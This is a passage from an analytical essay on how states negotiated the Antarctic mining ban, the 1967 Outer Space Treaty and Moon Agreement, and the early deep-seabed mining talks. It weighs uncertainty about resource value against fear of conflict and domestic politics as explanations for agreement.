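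Antarctica's low near-term value still mattered, because it meant that states gave up less through restraint than they would have lost through rivalry. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1989 that it would be "naive" to expect claimants to accept the compromise for long if they thought securing their territory was worth what it would take. A known oil field on the peninsula would have made Britain, Argentina and Chile willing to do more to secure theirs. The 1959 treaty is therefore good evidence that low economic value combined with fear of conflict can make a treaty possible, but poor evidence that a veil of uncertainty can. This judgement rests largely on a history written for the US Congress thirty years later, and evidence of what officials in the other eleven capitals believed could modify it.

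The compromise survived even the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands between Argentina and Britain, which claim much of the same part of Antarctica.

### Companies begin to ask about prospecting

In 1969 at least three companies asked treaty governments about prospecting in Antarctica. The enquiries caused trouble even though nobody had found anything. A claimant that licensed a survey under its own mining law would be acting as the owner, and states that rejected its claim would object. The claimant would object if the United States regulated a survey in its sector. Either step could revive the dispute that Article IV had put aside. The treaty's voting members, called consultative parties, discussed minerals informally in 1970 and put them on the formal agenda in 1972.

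Over the next few years expectations rose much faster than knowledge. In 1973 the drilling ship *Glomar Challenger* found traces of methane and ethane in the Ross Sea, and the price of oil rose sharply. Waller's *Death of a Treaty* (1989) cites an estimate, published in 1974, of up to 45 billion barrels of oil off West Antarctica. This was probably the rough US Geological Survey estimate that reached the press at about that time. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the Survey's estimate rested on "virtually no data" and that experts later discredited it. The gas traces were probably unrelated to petroleum too. But in 1975 a Texas firm applied to the State Department for a permit to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas, and the Soviet Union had set up a base near a mountain range to look for minerals.

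The State Department did not issue the permit. At a special meeting in Paris in 1976, the consultative parties disagreed widely about minerals but informally agreed to hold off on mineral activity. In 1977 they adopted a recommendation urging their nationals and other states to refrain from exploration and exploitation while the parties made progress towards agreed rules. This restraint was weak, since a state could argue that it lapsed if the talks failed. It also gave every government that disliked unregulated mining a reason to keep the talks going.

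The treaty parties dealt with fishing first, concluding a convention on marine living resources in 1980. They did so partly because many of them thought it an easier subject than minerals and hoped that success would help the later talks. Fleets were already catching fish and krill, the small crustaceans on which whales, seals and penguins feed, and governments expected the catch to grow. The convention therefore complicates the idea that agreement becomes harder once a resource has value. States agreed because they could see the damage to fish stocks, but the terms were looser than those they later negotiated for minerals. The Office of Technology Assessment points out, in *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, that fishing is allowed unless a rule prohibits it. The minerals convention of 1988 instead prohibited exploration and development unless its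 institutions authorised them.

In 1981 the consultative parties decided to negotiate on minerals "as a matter of urgency". According to the treaty handbook, this became possible because they had agreed, since their previous meeting two years earlier, on a paragraph about the position of states on sovereignty. No geological news prompted the decision. Before they would discuss minerals, governments wanted an assurance that the talks would not damage their legal positions.

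### Five reasons for negotiating early

The Office of Technology Assessment lists five reasons for the 1981 decision:

1. The 1959 treaty contained no rules on minerals.
2. Scientists knew the continent much better. They had identified many minerals that would interest companies if they occurred in large, rich deposits in relatively ice-free areas.
3. Technology had improved. Oil companies were working offshore in the Arctic, and mining companies were operating in the far north of Alaska, Canada, Sweden and the Soviet Union.
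4. Companies had shown interest since 1969, and prospecting without agreed rules could destabilise the treaty.
5. The parties believed that they were much more likely to reach an agreement before anyone made a major discovery.

The last reason is the argument Eisenhower made about space in 1960. In Antarctica, governments that already had some experience of a shared domain acted on the same belief. Some of the people involved said so at the time. At a 1985 workshop, according to the record of its *Panel Discussion on Nonliving Resources*, one argument for urgency was that it would be easier to balance development and environmental protection before anyone had identified concrete mineral interests. Others doubted that such a preventive deal would survive once states had both the motive and the technology to mine.

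The belief that a discovery would ruin the talks does not by itself show that a veil of uncertainty was at work. Governments might have held it because a discovery would reveal who stood to gain, or simply because it would make the prize larger. The Office of Technology Assessment stresses a third danger, that without rules a discovery might lead a company to start work under the law of its own country or of a country with a territorial claim, and the whole treaty system might then break down. It regards political stability as a primary reason for the talks, which makes fear of conflict as important in 1981 as in 1959.

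The consultative parties also wanted to keep control of Antarctic affairs. In 1982 Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, told the United Nations General Assembly that the uninhabited lands of Antarctica belonged to the international community, and from 1983 the Assembly discussed Antarctica every year. The consultative parties had long maintained that their claims and their record gave them special rights in Antarctica, and the fear that a larger body would take over encouraged them to finish the minerals talks. This motive has nothing to do with uncertainty about minerals and, if anything, suggests that the parties thought the continent might one day be worth controlling.

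### How the 1988 convention divided control

The talks took six years and twelve sessions. On 2 June 1988, 33 states adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which neither banned nor promoted mining. It divided mining projects into stages and required more agreement as a project became more serious.

| Stage | Who would decide | What approval would require |
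|---|---|---|
| Prospecting, such as seismic surveys | The state sponsoring the company | Nine months' notice to the other parties, but no permit |
| Opening an area to exploration | A commission of all the consultative parties | Consensus |
| Terms for a particular project | A committee for that area, with four claimants and six other states | Two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the claimants and a majority of the others |

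If all ten members of a committee voted, a project would need at least three votes from claimants and at least four from the other states. Any two claimants or any three of the other states could therefore block it. The state that claimed the area always had a seat, as did the United States and the Soviet Union. Three of the ten had to be developing countries.

Claimants and non-claimants both made concessions. Claimants would never have exclusive rights to minerals in their sectors. In return they gained access to the rest of the continent, and for the first time an Antarctic agreement gave them special rights because they were claimants. The United States did not want any single state to have a veto, but it accepted consensus for opening an area as long as the committees decided by majority afterwards, when companies would have money at risk. Claimants wanted strong committees because other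 states would outnumber them in the commission, and many non-claimants wanted a strong commission for the same reason.

Governments could rank the terms because they knew whether they were claimants, even though they did not know which sector held oil. The division between claimants and non-claimants explains most of the convention's structure. The convention gave the two groups offsetting vetoes, so that each could agree to rules it did not control.

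Uncertainty about the total value had a clearer effect. As in the island example, negotiators postponed the clauses they could not value. The convention did not specify taxes, royalties or the full rules on liability for damage, and it left most technical requirements to the future institutions. Speakers at the 1985 workshop had said that too little was known about the economics of Antarctic mining to write a precise formula for sharing revenue.

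Governments still fought over shares they could foresee. In 1987 claimants discussed asking for a special share of the revenue. Even before anyone had found a deposit to mine, Australia, a large mineral exporter, feared that other governments would subsidise Antarctic mines and undercut its own producers. Revenue and subsidies were still in dispute two days before the convention was adopted, and observers widely regarded Australia as one of the states least satisfied with the result.

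### Why Australia and France abandoned it

The convention could enter into force only if 16 of the 20 consultative parties that had adopted it ratified it, including all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union. Any one of these nine governments could therefore block it, and two did so within a year.

Waller attributes the convention's failure mainly to growing concern for the Antarctic environment. Greenpeace and a coalition of more than 200 other environmental groups had opposed any agreement that allowed mining. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. The French explorer Jacques-Yves Cousteau collected a million signatures in France against the convention. In April the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, said that the convention only pretended to control mining strictly, and France withdrew its support. In Australia, the foreign minister and the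 environment minister had both backed the convention as the best available protection, but the opposition and the Senate came out against it. On 22 May Prime Minister Bob Hawke, whom Cousteau had also lobbied, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a permanent ban on mining.

Nobody had discovered anything in the meantime, so the convention's failure cannot be explained by exploration having shown which countries would gain from mining. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Summary, Issues, and Options* that no one would develop an oil field or a metal mine in Antarctica for about three decades, if ever. The growth in the number of parties from 12 to 20 does not explain the failure either, because the two governments that left were among the original 12.

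The stakes changed in domestic politics rather than in Antarctica. Few voters cared about the continent in 1959, but by 1989 a government could gain support by protecting it. Mining was still decades away, so a ban did not require Hawke or Rocard to give up any income their governments could have expected. Antarctica's low near-term value made a ban easy to accept, as it had made restraint easy to accept thirty years earlier. Rothwell records that some states suspected the two leaders of reacting to the growing power of green parties. For Australia, a ban also removed the danger of subsidised competition, though it is hard to say how much this mattered compared with the public campaign.

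Other governments resisted a permanent mining ban because they did not know what they would be giving up. The US State Department thought that mining would come sooner or later and preferred to regulate it. A newspaper reported the British view that the continent is so vast that it would be unwise to give up the chance of extracting scarce minerals one day. Christopher Beeby, the New Zealand diplomat who had chaired the talks, pointed out that the convention already prohibited mining until every party agreed to allow it. Uncertainty about how much the minerals were worth worked against agreement here, because a state that thinks they may someday be worth a great deal will hesitate to renounce them for good, even if it expects them to be worthless for the next thirty years.

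New Zealand had made an earlier attempt at a ban in 1975, when it proposed making Antarctica a world park. Chile supported the idea, but the parties never formally put it on their agenda. Governments knew even less about the minerals in 1975 than in 1989, so if ignorance were the deciding factor, the earlier proposal should have done better. But it asked for more. It would have placed the continent under international administration, while the Australian and French plan left the treaty and the claims as they were. It also came just after the oil shock, when governments were inclined to believe the large estimates.

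### The mining ban and the year 2048

Support for the convention kept shrinking. Only 19 states had signed by the deadline in November 1989, and in February 1990 New Zealand set ratification aside. No state ever ratified the convention. The consultative parties began a special meeting on environmental protection in 1990, and in October 1991 they signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection in Madrid. Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol prohibits all mineral resource activities except scientific research. The protocol took effect in January 1998.

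The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say that it expires in 2048. Until January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, the consultative parties can change the ban only if they all agree. From then on, any one of them can call a review conference. A change would then need the support of a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. To take effect, it would also need ratification by three-quarters of the consultative parties, including every state that had that status in 1991. Even then, mining would remain illegal unless binding rules for it were in force.

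The early consultative parties thus keep a veto over any change, but it becomes easier to start the process and to leave afterwards. If a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice that it is withdrawing from the ban, and the withdrawal takes effect two years later. The United States had held out in mid-1991 until the draft included an exit of this kind. Such a clause is what one would expect from Koremenos's argument about renegotiation. A government that did not know what the minerals would be worth to its successors accepted a very long commitment once it had an exit. It would have been less likely to accept if it had expected to want the minerals soon.

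The ban was still in force in 2026, though some states suspect others of preparing for its end. Such suspicions are hard to settle because a seismic survey for oil looks almost the same as one for science. The Office of Technology Assessment said the difference was largely one of intent, and that the practical distinction was that states must share the results of research freely. As early as the 1985 workshop, Roger Wilson, who presented Greenpeace's case, questioned surveys by a Japanese ship and by an American one whose owners had at first received promises of private funding.

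More recently, suspicion has centred on the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a Russian survey ship. In May 2024 British newspapers reported evidence given to a House of Commons committee that Russian surveys had pointed to about 511 billion barrels of oil in and around the Weddell Sea, in an area that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim. Russia told the British government that the work was scientific. The figure is more than eleven times the 1974 estimate and should be treated with similar caution, because a seismic survey can only identify rock formations that might hold oil.

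Relations among the parties have also become more strained. *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks* (Walters, 2026) describes a split between states of the global North and South over the detention of a marine biologist, a dispute that involves Russia and Ukraine. But outsiders can now follow such disputes sooner. After pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, the parties published the minutes of their 2026 meeting in record time (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*).

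Mining in Antarctica has so far been too expensive to put the ban to a serious test. The geologist Patrick Quilty noted in The Strategist's *Antarctica* (2013) that offshore exploration had reached a depth of only about 200 metres in the 1980s, but that by 2013 ships routinely drilled in 1,500 metres of water, farther from the worst of the sea ice. He still considered economics the greatest deterrent and expected states to renegotiate if someone found a valuable enough resource. Finding one would take exploratory drilling, which the protocol forbids along with mining. The governments that review the ban after 2048 may therefore know little more about what it costs them than those that signed it in 1991.

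## Outer space: the 1967 treaty and the 1979 Moon Agreement

States have also negotiated twice about the Moon, once before anyone had landed on it and once after. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The Moon Agreement of 1979 added rules on the Moon's minerals. It has 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China have never signed it.

Like Antarctica, space had little commercial value in the 1960s, but its military value was high. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead to another continent, and both superpowers were soon photographing each other's territory from orbit. The 1967 treaty therefore shows what rivals will agree on when part of a domain already matters greatly to them.

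### From Sputnik to a treaty

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Lawyers disagreed about how soon to write rules for space. Some wanted rules early because governments had failed to put the atomic bomb under international control in the mid-1940s, before the arms race took hold. Others wanted to wait for facts. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, quotes the US Navy's chief lawyer, who thought writing laws for space was as futile as drawing up a highway code without knowing how cars perform.

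Governments began with statements of principle, and then made some of them binding:

- In December 1961 a resolution of the UN General Assembly declared that international law applied in space and that no state could claim the Moon or other celestial bodies.
- In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
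- In October 1963 General Assembly Resolution 1884 called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space.
- In December 1963 the Assembly adopted a broader declaration of legal principles.

The resolutions were not binding. In May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty, and on 16 June the two superpowers submitted drafts. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, later recalled that the two sides were in 80 per cent agreement when talks began in July. They had copied much of the text, sometimes word for word, from the resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty. They settled the rest by December and signed the treaty on 27 January 1967. The US Senate approved it that April by 88 votes to 0.

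### What the treaty bans and what it leaves alone

The treaty has three main prohibitions. No state may appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty or by using or occupying it. No state may put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on a celestial body or anywhere else in space. And no state may build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres on celestial bodies.

| Activity | Who was doing it by January 1967 | What the treaty does |
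|---|---|---|
| Spying and communicating by satellite | Both superpowers | Allows it |
| Keeping nuclear missiles that would cross space on their way to a target | Both superpowers | Allows it |
| Developing weapons against satellites | The United States, among others | Leaves most types alone |
| Putting conventional weapons in orbit | Nobody | Leaves it alone |
| Putting nuclear weapons in orbit | Nobody, though the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would travel part of the way round the Earth | Bans it |
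| Building military bases on the Moon | Nobody | Bans it |
| Claiming territory on the Moon | Nobody | Bans it |

This closely matches the earlier prediction that such treaties would exempt valuable existing uses and firmly prohibit only what nobody was doing. Some omissions were deliberate. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement partly because it would keep communications satellites, the one space business with obvious prospects, out of the talks. Conventional weapons in orbit are a slight exception, since the treaty did not ban them even though nobody had any there. India's delegation called that omission "disastrous". The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the military clauses as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition" while protecting the uses of space that helped stabilise deterrence.

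### How useful bombs in orbit would have been

The ban on orbital nuclear weapons is the part of the treaty most likely to have made a country give up something it wanted. But the records that Buono draws on show that most senior American officials saw little use in such weapons. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that satellites would always be a poor choice for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense forbade the Air Force to plan for orbital weapons. In 1962 the CIA estimated that a Soviet orbital weapon would be inferior to ordinary missiles until the end of the decade, because it would be less accurate, slower to respond and more vulnerable. That September Roswell Gilpatric, President Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that putting such weapons in orbit was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future.

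The US Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They argued in 1962 that technical progress might soon make orbital weapons competitive with missiles launched from land or submarines, and that a ban without inspections would let the Soviet Union develop such a weapon in secret. Thomas Schelling, an economist and leading theorist of arms control, did not expect bombs in orbit to replace any existing weapon, but thought they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack riskier. The people who wanted to keep orbital weapons available were those who thought they might prove valuable. As with Antarctic minerals, uncertainty about value was a reason to refuse a ban.

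In May 1962 Kennedy set up a committee on space negotiations, with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, as its executive secretary. The committee first advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space because the proposal did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union could instead declare that they would not orbit such weapons, and each monitor the other with its own equipment. In October he chose this option over the objections of the Joint Chiefs. The Soviets rejected it during the Cuban missile crisis, saying that any such ban would have to come with the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia.

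The Soviet position changed the following year, after the test ban. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on them. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly proposed a ban, and the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 within a month.

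Because orbital bombs had little value, cheating would have gained the Soviets little, and Washington could do without inspections. The island examples did not cover this effect. Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance acknowledged to the Senate in 1967 that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without the United States noticing, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. In Fearon's terms, low value made both parts of cooperation easier, since the two sides had less to bargain over and less need to enforce the agreement.

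The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system came closest to being a banned weapon that one side wanted. It would send a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had completed a circle. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, away from the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test two days before it signed the treaty. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, said in November 1967 that the system did not break the treaty, because the missile did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought that it did. The Soviets stopped testing in 1971, but a 1991 Russian military report attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of effective American missile defences for the weapon to get around. On this evidence, both governments interpreted the ban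 narrowly when one of them wanted a weapon, although it held easily for weapons that neither cared much about.

### Spy satellites

The Soviet Union had argued for years that spying from orbit violated its sovereignty. The CIA worried that Soviet negotiators would attach a ban on spy satellites to any ban on orbital bombs. The United States would almost certainly have refused that combination, because it relied on satellites to count Soviet missiles.

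Moscow dropped its objection in the summer of 1963. Buono's explanation is that Soviet spy satellites were becoming useful and that Soviet leaders had slowly realised secrecy was hurting them, because it led Americans to overestimate their forces. A government changed its position after learning about its own prospects, the kind of evidence described in the first section as likely to be the most informative. But the change made agreement easier. The two sides were opposed while only the United States gained much from spy satellites, and they wanted the same rule once both gained from them. Knowing that they shared an interest helped them agree, and a thicker veil of uncertainty would only have delayed the agreement.

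### What the negotiators fought over in 1966

The talks nearly failed over the remaining 20 per cent of the text. The hardest disputes concerned access to stations on Earth and on the Moon.

The United States had agreements with several countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, that let it track its spacecraft from stations on their territory. The Soviet Union had far fewer such agreements. It demanded that any country that let one party use a tracking station offer the same access to every other party. Both governments could see that the Soviet Union would gain from this. Rusk said that he could open American territory to Soviet trackers but could not compel other countries to do so, and warned that the two superpowers might end up as the only signatories.

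The United States wanted full access to foreign installations on the Moon at all times. The Soviet Union would accept visits only "on a basis of reciprocity", and the Americans feared that it could avoid inspection by never asking to inspect anyone else. The Soviets eventually gave up their demand on tracking stations in exchange for American acceptance of reciprocity and advance notice for visits. A visit to a Moon base was a remote prospect for both sides, whereas tracking stations were already in use.

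Developing countries had also worked out their interests. UN membership had grown from 82 in 1958 to 123 by 1967, and most of the new members had no prospect of launching anything. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, wanted countries that explored space to commit to providing facilities to those that could not. Brazil asked to move the promise that exploration would benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, from the preamble into the first article. It succeeded, but the article does not say what countries with rockets owe to those without them. Critics asked at the time whether "benefit" meant money, technology or only scientific data.

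Nobody could be certain which superpower would gain more from the Moon, though both would obviously gain more than almost every other country. The treaty's negotiators could write a clear rule against claiming territory, but on sharing the benefits they agreed only on a phrase that each side could interpret as it liked.

### Whether it mattered that nobody knew who would land first

If there was a veil of uncertainty behind the 1967 treaty, it most likely concerned the race to the Moon. The winner would have the first chance to claim land there, and in early 1966 it was unclear who would win. The Soviet Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon that February. The first American soft landing came about four months later, after Johnson had proposed the treaty.

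American officials said repeatedly that they wanted rules before people arrived. In December 1965 Goldberg told the General Assembly that the need for a treaty on celestial bodies would be real within a few years. After Luna 9, State Department lawyers worried that a crewed landing might happen before countries could formally ban claims. The department warned in a position paper that such claims would carry existing conflicts into space and restrict access to the Moon. In *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty Governing Exploration*, Johnson (1966) said that "the time is ripe for action" and "We should not lose time." Goldberg (1966) sent the United Nations the American draft, *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, with a letter saying that the speed of progress in space allowed "no delay".

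The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* goes further and argues that each side gave up the chance to claim the Moon because it feared losing the race there. American intelligence told Johnson that the Soviets were on course to reach the Moon. In fact their programme was in serious trouble, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had died in January 1966. A ban on claims would protect whichever side came second. The reasoning is the same as in the island example, where two states with even odds of reaching the metal prefer to share it.

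The article's main document is a 1966 State Department paper, *Space Goals After the Lunar Landing*, most of which stayed secret until 1985. The paper confirms that officials thought the race was undecided, and it lists the proposed treaty among the agreements that might "de-fuse" it. But the paper's stated purpose was to slow down expensive programmes after the landing, and its cover memo said the savings could go to foreign aid and domestic needs. It does not show that Johnson offered the treaty because he expected to lose. The evidence on the Soviet side is weaker still. The article says that Nikita Khrushchev understood what Korolev's death meant, but Khrushchev had already fallen from power in 1964. The article's author also wants to end the ban on owning land in space and blames the treaty for decades of slow progress, so he has a reason to present it as a bargain to stop the race.

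The history of the ban on claims suggests that a government's chances of winning the space race had little effect on its support for the ban. Eisenhower proposed it in 1960, when the Soviets seemed to be ahead. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1961, months after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Both superpowers supported it again in 1963 and 1967. If their support had depended on whether they expected to win, it should have changed as their chances did.

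The United States did not try to get out of the ban on territorial claims after it won the race to the Moon. When its astronauts planted the American flag in July 1969, NASA declared that this was not a claim to territory. Congress had insisted on an American flag rather than a UN one, but its members cited national pride and the fact that the United States had paid for the trip. The treaty may have restrained the United States, since breaking it would have damaged the country's reputation. A simpler reason is that the United States had no use for sovereignty over the Moon. It could land where it wished, and it gained more from the general rule that no country could close off part of space. Uncertainty about the race probably explains why Washington was in a hurry in 1966, but it isn't needed to explain why either side accepted the rule.

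### Tension between the superpowers

Many critics thought countries gave up nothing by signing the treaty. When the negotiators finished, the *Chicago Tribune* said that there was nothing to gain from a military installation on the Moon. The historian Walter McDougall later mocked the idea that, without a treaty, astronauts with flags and ray guns would have gone to war there.

Another explanation is the danger that the two powers posed to each other. Kennedy's arms control agency warned of a "grim game" in which each side would build new space weapons to counter the other's, until neither government controlled the process. Nuclear tests had already shown some of the danger. In July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. The blast knocked out street lights in Hawaii and left a belt of radiation that damaged at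 least six satellites, including a Soviet one, Britain's first and several American ones. Kennedy began to worry that more tests would endanger his own astronauts. The ban on nuclear tests in space was therefore not really pre-emptive, because both powers had already carried out such tests and learned that they could harm more than the enemy's satellites.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made arms control more urgent. By 1966 the United States was also fighting in Vietnam, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war. On this reading, the treaty came about because the Cold War was dangerous, which is partly why it appeals to people who want a precedent for AI, such as the policy writer Verity Harding.

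Tension does seem to have motivated the treaty, but it cannot explain the terms. The two governments were just as afraid of each other's ballistic missiles, which the treaty did not restrict. High tension did not always produce agreement either, since the Soviets rejected the ban on orbital weapons in the middle of the Cuban crisis. As in Antarctica, the rivals agreed to limits that spared them an expensive contest and took away little that either wanted. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the treaty on roughly these grounds in 1967, telling the Senate that it would not hold back American military work in space and that such work would probably increase.

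### The Moon Agreement

In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a new treaty on the Moon. Argentina had made a proposal the year before, but it drew little notice. The Soviet draft repeated much of the 1967 treaty but added that no state, organisation or person could own the Moon's surface or what lay beneath it. The Soviet Union had lost the race to the Moon in 1969, so it had an obvious interest in such a rule, which fits the argument from uncertainty. The United States showed some support at first, and submitted amendments and later its own draft.

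Besides a ban on ownership, developing countries wanted the Moon to be the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase they had also used for the deep seabed. Many of them took it to mean that everyone already owned the minerals jointly, so whoever mined them owed the rest a share. Western critics thought that nobody owned the minerals and anyone who could reach them was free to take them. The final text adopted the phrase and committed parties to set up an international regime once mining was about to become feasible. One of the regime's purposes would be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that had contributed to exploration.

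The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote in December 1979. It took effect in 1984, after five states had ratified it, but the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists only 11 signatories and 17 parties. France and India, which both launch their own satellites, signed it but have not ratified it.

Rising value cannot explain this failure. Scientists at the US Bureau of Mines had been studying ways to process lunar rock since 1965, but they meant to use the products in space. One of the bureau's research directors said that even pure platinum would cost too much to bring back to Earth. By 1979 nobody had visited the Moon for seven years, and no government had firm plans to go back. The number of states does not explain the failure either, because the Assembly agreed on a text. The agreement failed afterwards, when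 the states with rockets had to decide whether to join.

In the United States, the L-5 Society, a small group of enthusiasts founded in the 1970s to promote settlements in space, organised the opposition to the Moon Agreement. It sent the lawyer Leigh Ratiner to argue before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where he asked what company would invest billions of dollars in lunar mining before it knew the rules for the profits. Alexander Haig, then president of the aerospace firm United Technologies, wrote to the State Department that developing countries wanted control of raw materials and a right to the technology needed to extract them. Other firms warned that much of this technology also had military uses. Two senior senators, Jacob Javits and Frank Church, urged the administration to hold back, and a third of the committee pledged in writing to oppose the treaty. State Department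 officials tried to reassure business, and one aide said that companies could still profit from the Moon if there was any profit to be made there. Ronald Reagan's administration came out against the agreement in 1981, and no president has sent it to the Senate.

This campaign shows how a group can form around profits that are decades away. Because the profits were so distant, the issue was unimportant to most voters and much of the government, which gave a few committed opponents unusual influence. In 1967 no comparable group had a reason to fight the ban on territorial claims, since a company could hope to mine the Moon even if its government could not own it.

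Lobbying in Washington does not explain why the Soviet Union stayed out, since Soviet leaders had no aerospace companies to please. Javits and Church feared that the agreement would favour the Soviet Union, because a state programme could exploit the Moon under the guise of research. Soviet leaders evidently did not see enough advantage in this to join. According to Buono, the agreement failed because both superpowers defended a right to exploit natural resources in space.

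The common-heritage clause is therefore the better explanation. Under it, the few countries that might one day mine the Moon would promise part of the proceeds to the many that would not, and every government knew which group it was in. Nobody knew what the minerals were worth, so the negotiators left the details for later, as we would expect from the island example. But leaving the details for later reassures a party only if it might end up on either side of the bargain. To an American mining company, a sharing rule that had not yet been written looked like a commitment to pay with no set limit.

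The 1967 treaty and the 1979 Moon Agreement followed very different events, but the clearest difference between them is that the Moon Agreement began to turn a vague promise to share into an obligation. The 1967 treaty could have failed as the Moon Agreement did if its first article had said what countries with rockets owed to the others.

### Prospects since then

Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of a state whose view of the Moon Agreement changed with its prospects in space. It joined in 2012, when it had little space activity. It gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2023, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* connects the decision with the country's plans for a space industry and its participation in the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon. Pressure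 from new partners could have mattered as much as any calculation about minerals.

Countries that expect to mine in space have meanwhile written their own rules. Finnigan (2023) notes that the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan all have national laws on space resources, and that all four have joined the Artemis Accords but not the Moon Agreement. At the 2026 session of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee*, a delegate described NASA's plans for a lasting presence on the Moon and said no further legally binding agreements were needed.

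The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also under more strain than it was during the Cold War. In February 2024 American officials publicly expressed concern about a Russian weapon that would attack satellites with a nuclear explosion in orbit. Kimball (2024) writes in *Keeping Outer Space Nuclear Weapons Free* that deploying it would violate the 1967 treaty. Officials in the 1960s had judged orbital bombs mainly as a way to hit cities, and missiles were better for that. Satellites are now a much more valuable target. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) notes that SpaceX operates thousands of them and that Ukrainian soldiers use satellite internet to direct fire and fly drones against Russian forces. A bomb that disabled satellites over a wide area would hurt Russia too, as Starfish Prime hurt the United States, but it would do more harm to a country that depended more on satellites.

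## The deep seabed: the 1971 arms treaty and the mining negotiations

In 1967 the minerals of the deep seabed seemed likely to be mined much sooner than those of Antarctica or the Moon. Many delegates at the United Nations thought the ocean floor held enough metal for thousands of years, and some expected companies to be mining it within a decade. States still agreed in 1971 to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, which counts against the idea that early agreement requires low near-term value. They negotiated over the minerals for more than ten years, and in 1982 the United States voted against the resulting treaty.

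### The estimates behind Arvid Pardo's speech

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, gave a speech that took up two meetings. The record of the first, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), contains most of his figures, which concerned manganese nodules. These are metal-rich, roughly potato-shaped lumps that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly several kilometres down. Scientists had known about them since the 1870s. Pardo quoted at length from a 1965 book by the American engineer John Mero, which estimated how much metal the Pacific nodules contained.

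| Metal | Mero's estimate for the Pacific (billion tons) | Years of supply at 1960 consumption | Years of supply from known reserves on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 | 150,000 | 100 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 | 200,000 | 40 |
| Copper | 7.9 | 6,000 | 40 |

Pardo was wrong to describe these calculations as conservative. The estimates available to Mero ranged from 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons of nodules. The manganese in the table alone weighs about four times as much as all the nodules in the lowest estimate, so Mero must have worked from near the top of the range. Later estimates are much smaller, though they usually cover less of the ocean. A common estimate for the richest known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, is about 21 billion tonnes of nodules containing some 270 million tonnes of nickel. That much nickel is less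 than 2 per cent of Mero's figure for the whole Pacific, but it would meet the world's present demand for 70 years or more.

Mero was also optimistic about profits. He thought a company could mine and process nodules for about $28.50 a ton and recover metal worth $40 to $100. But he calculated that a mine big enough to supply all the nickel used in the United States would produce three times as much manganese as the country used and twice as much cobalt. Selling that much would have driven prices down. Pardo saw that this would hurt countries that exported the same metals from mines on land, but he did not apply the point to Mero's profit estimates.

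U Thant, the UN secretary-general, was more cautious. In February 1968 he reported that most people in the business thought the nodules' economic potential was highly uncertain and would remain so for years, perhaps one or two decades (quoted in Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne 2002, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*). Governments therefore faced great level uncertainty, since the minerals might be worth a fortune or nothing.

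Pardo wanted the General Assembly to declare the seabed the common heritage of mankind and to create an agency that would hold it in trust for all countries. He said governments should consider this before events took "an irreversible course". A member of the US House of Representatives had already called the proposal premature and asked "why the rush?", arguing that new legal barriers would discourage investment before anyone had developed the means to mine the seabed.

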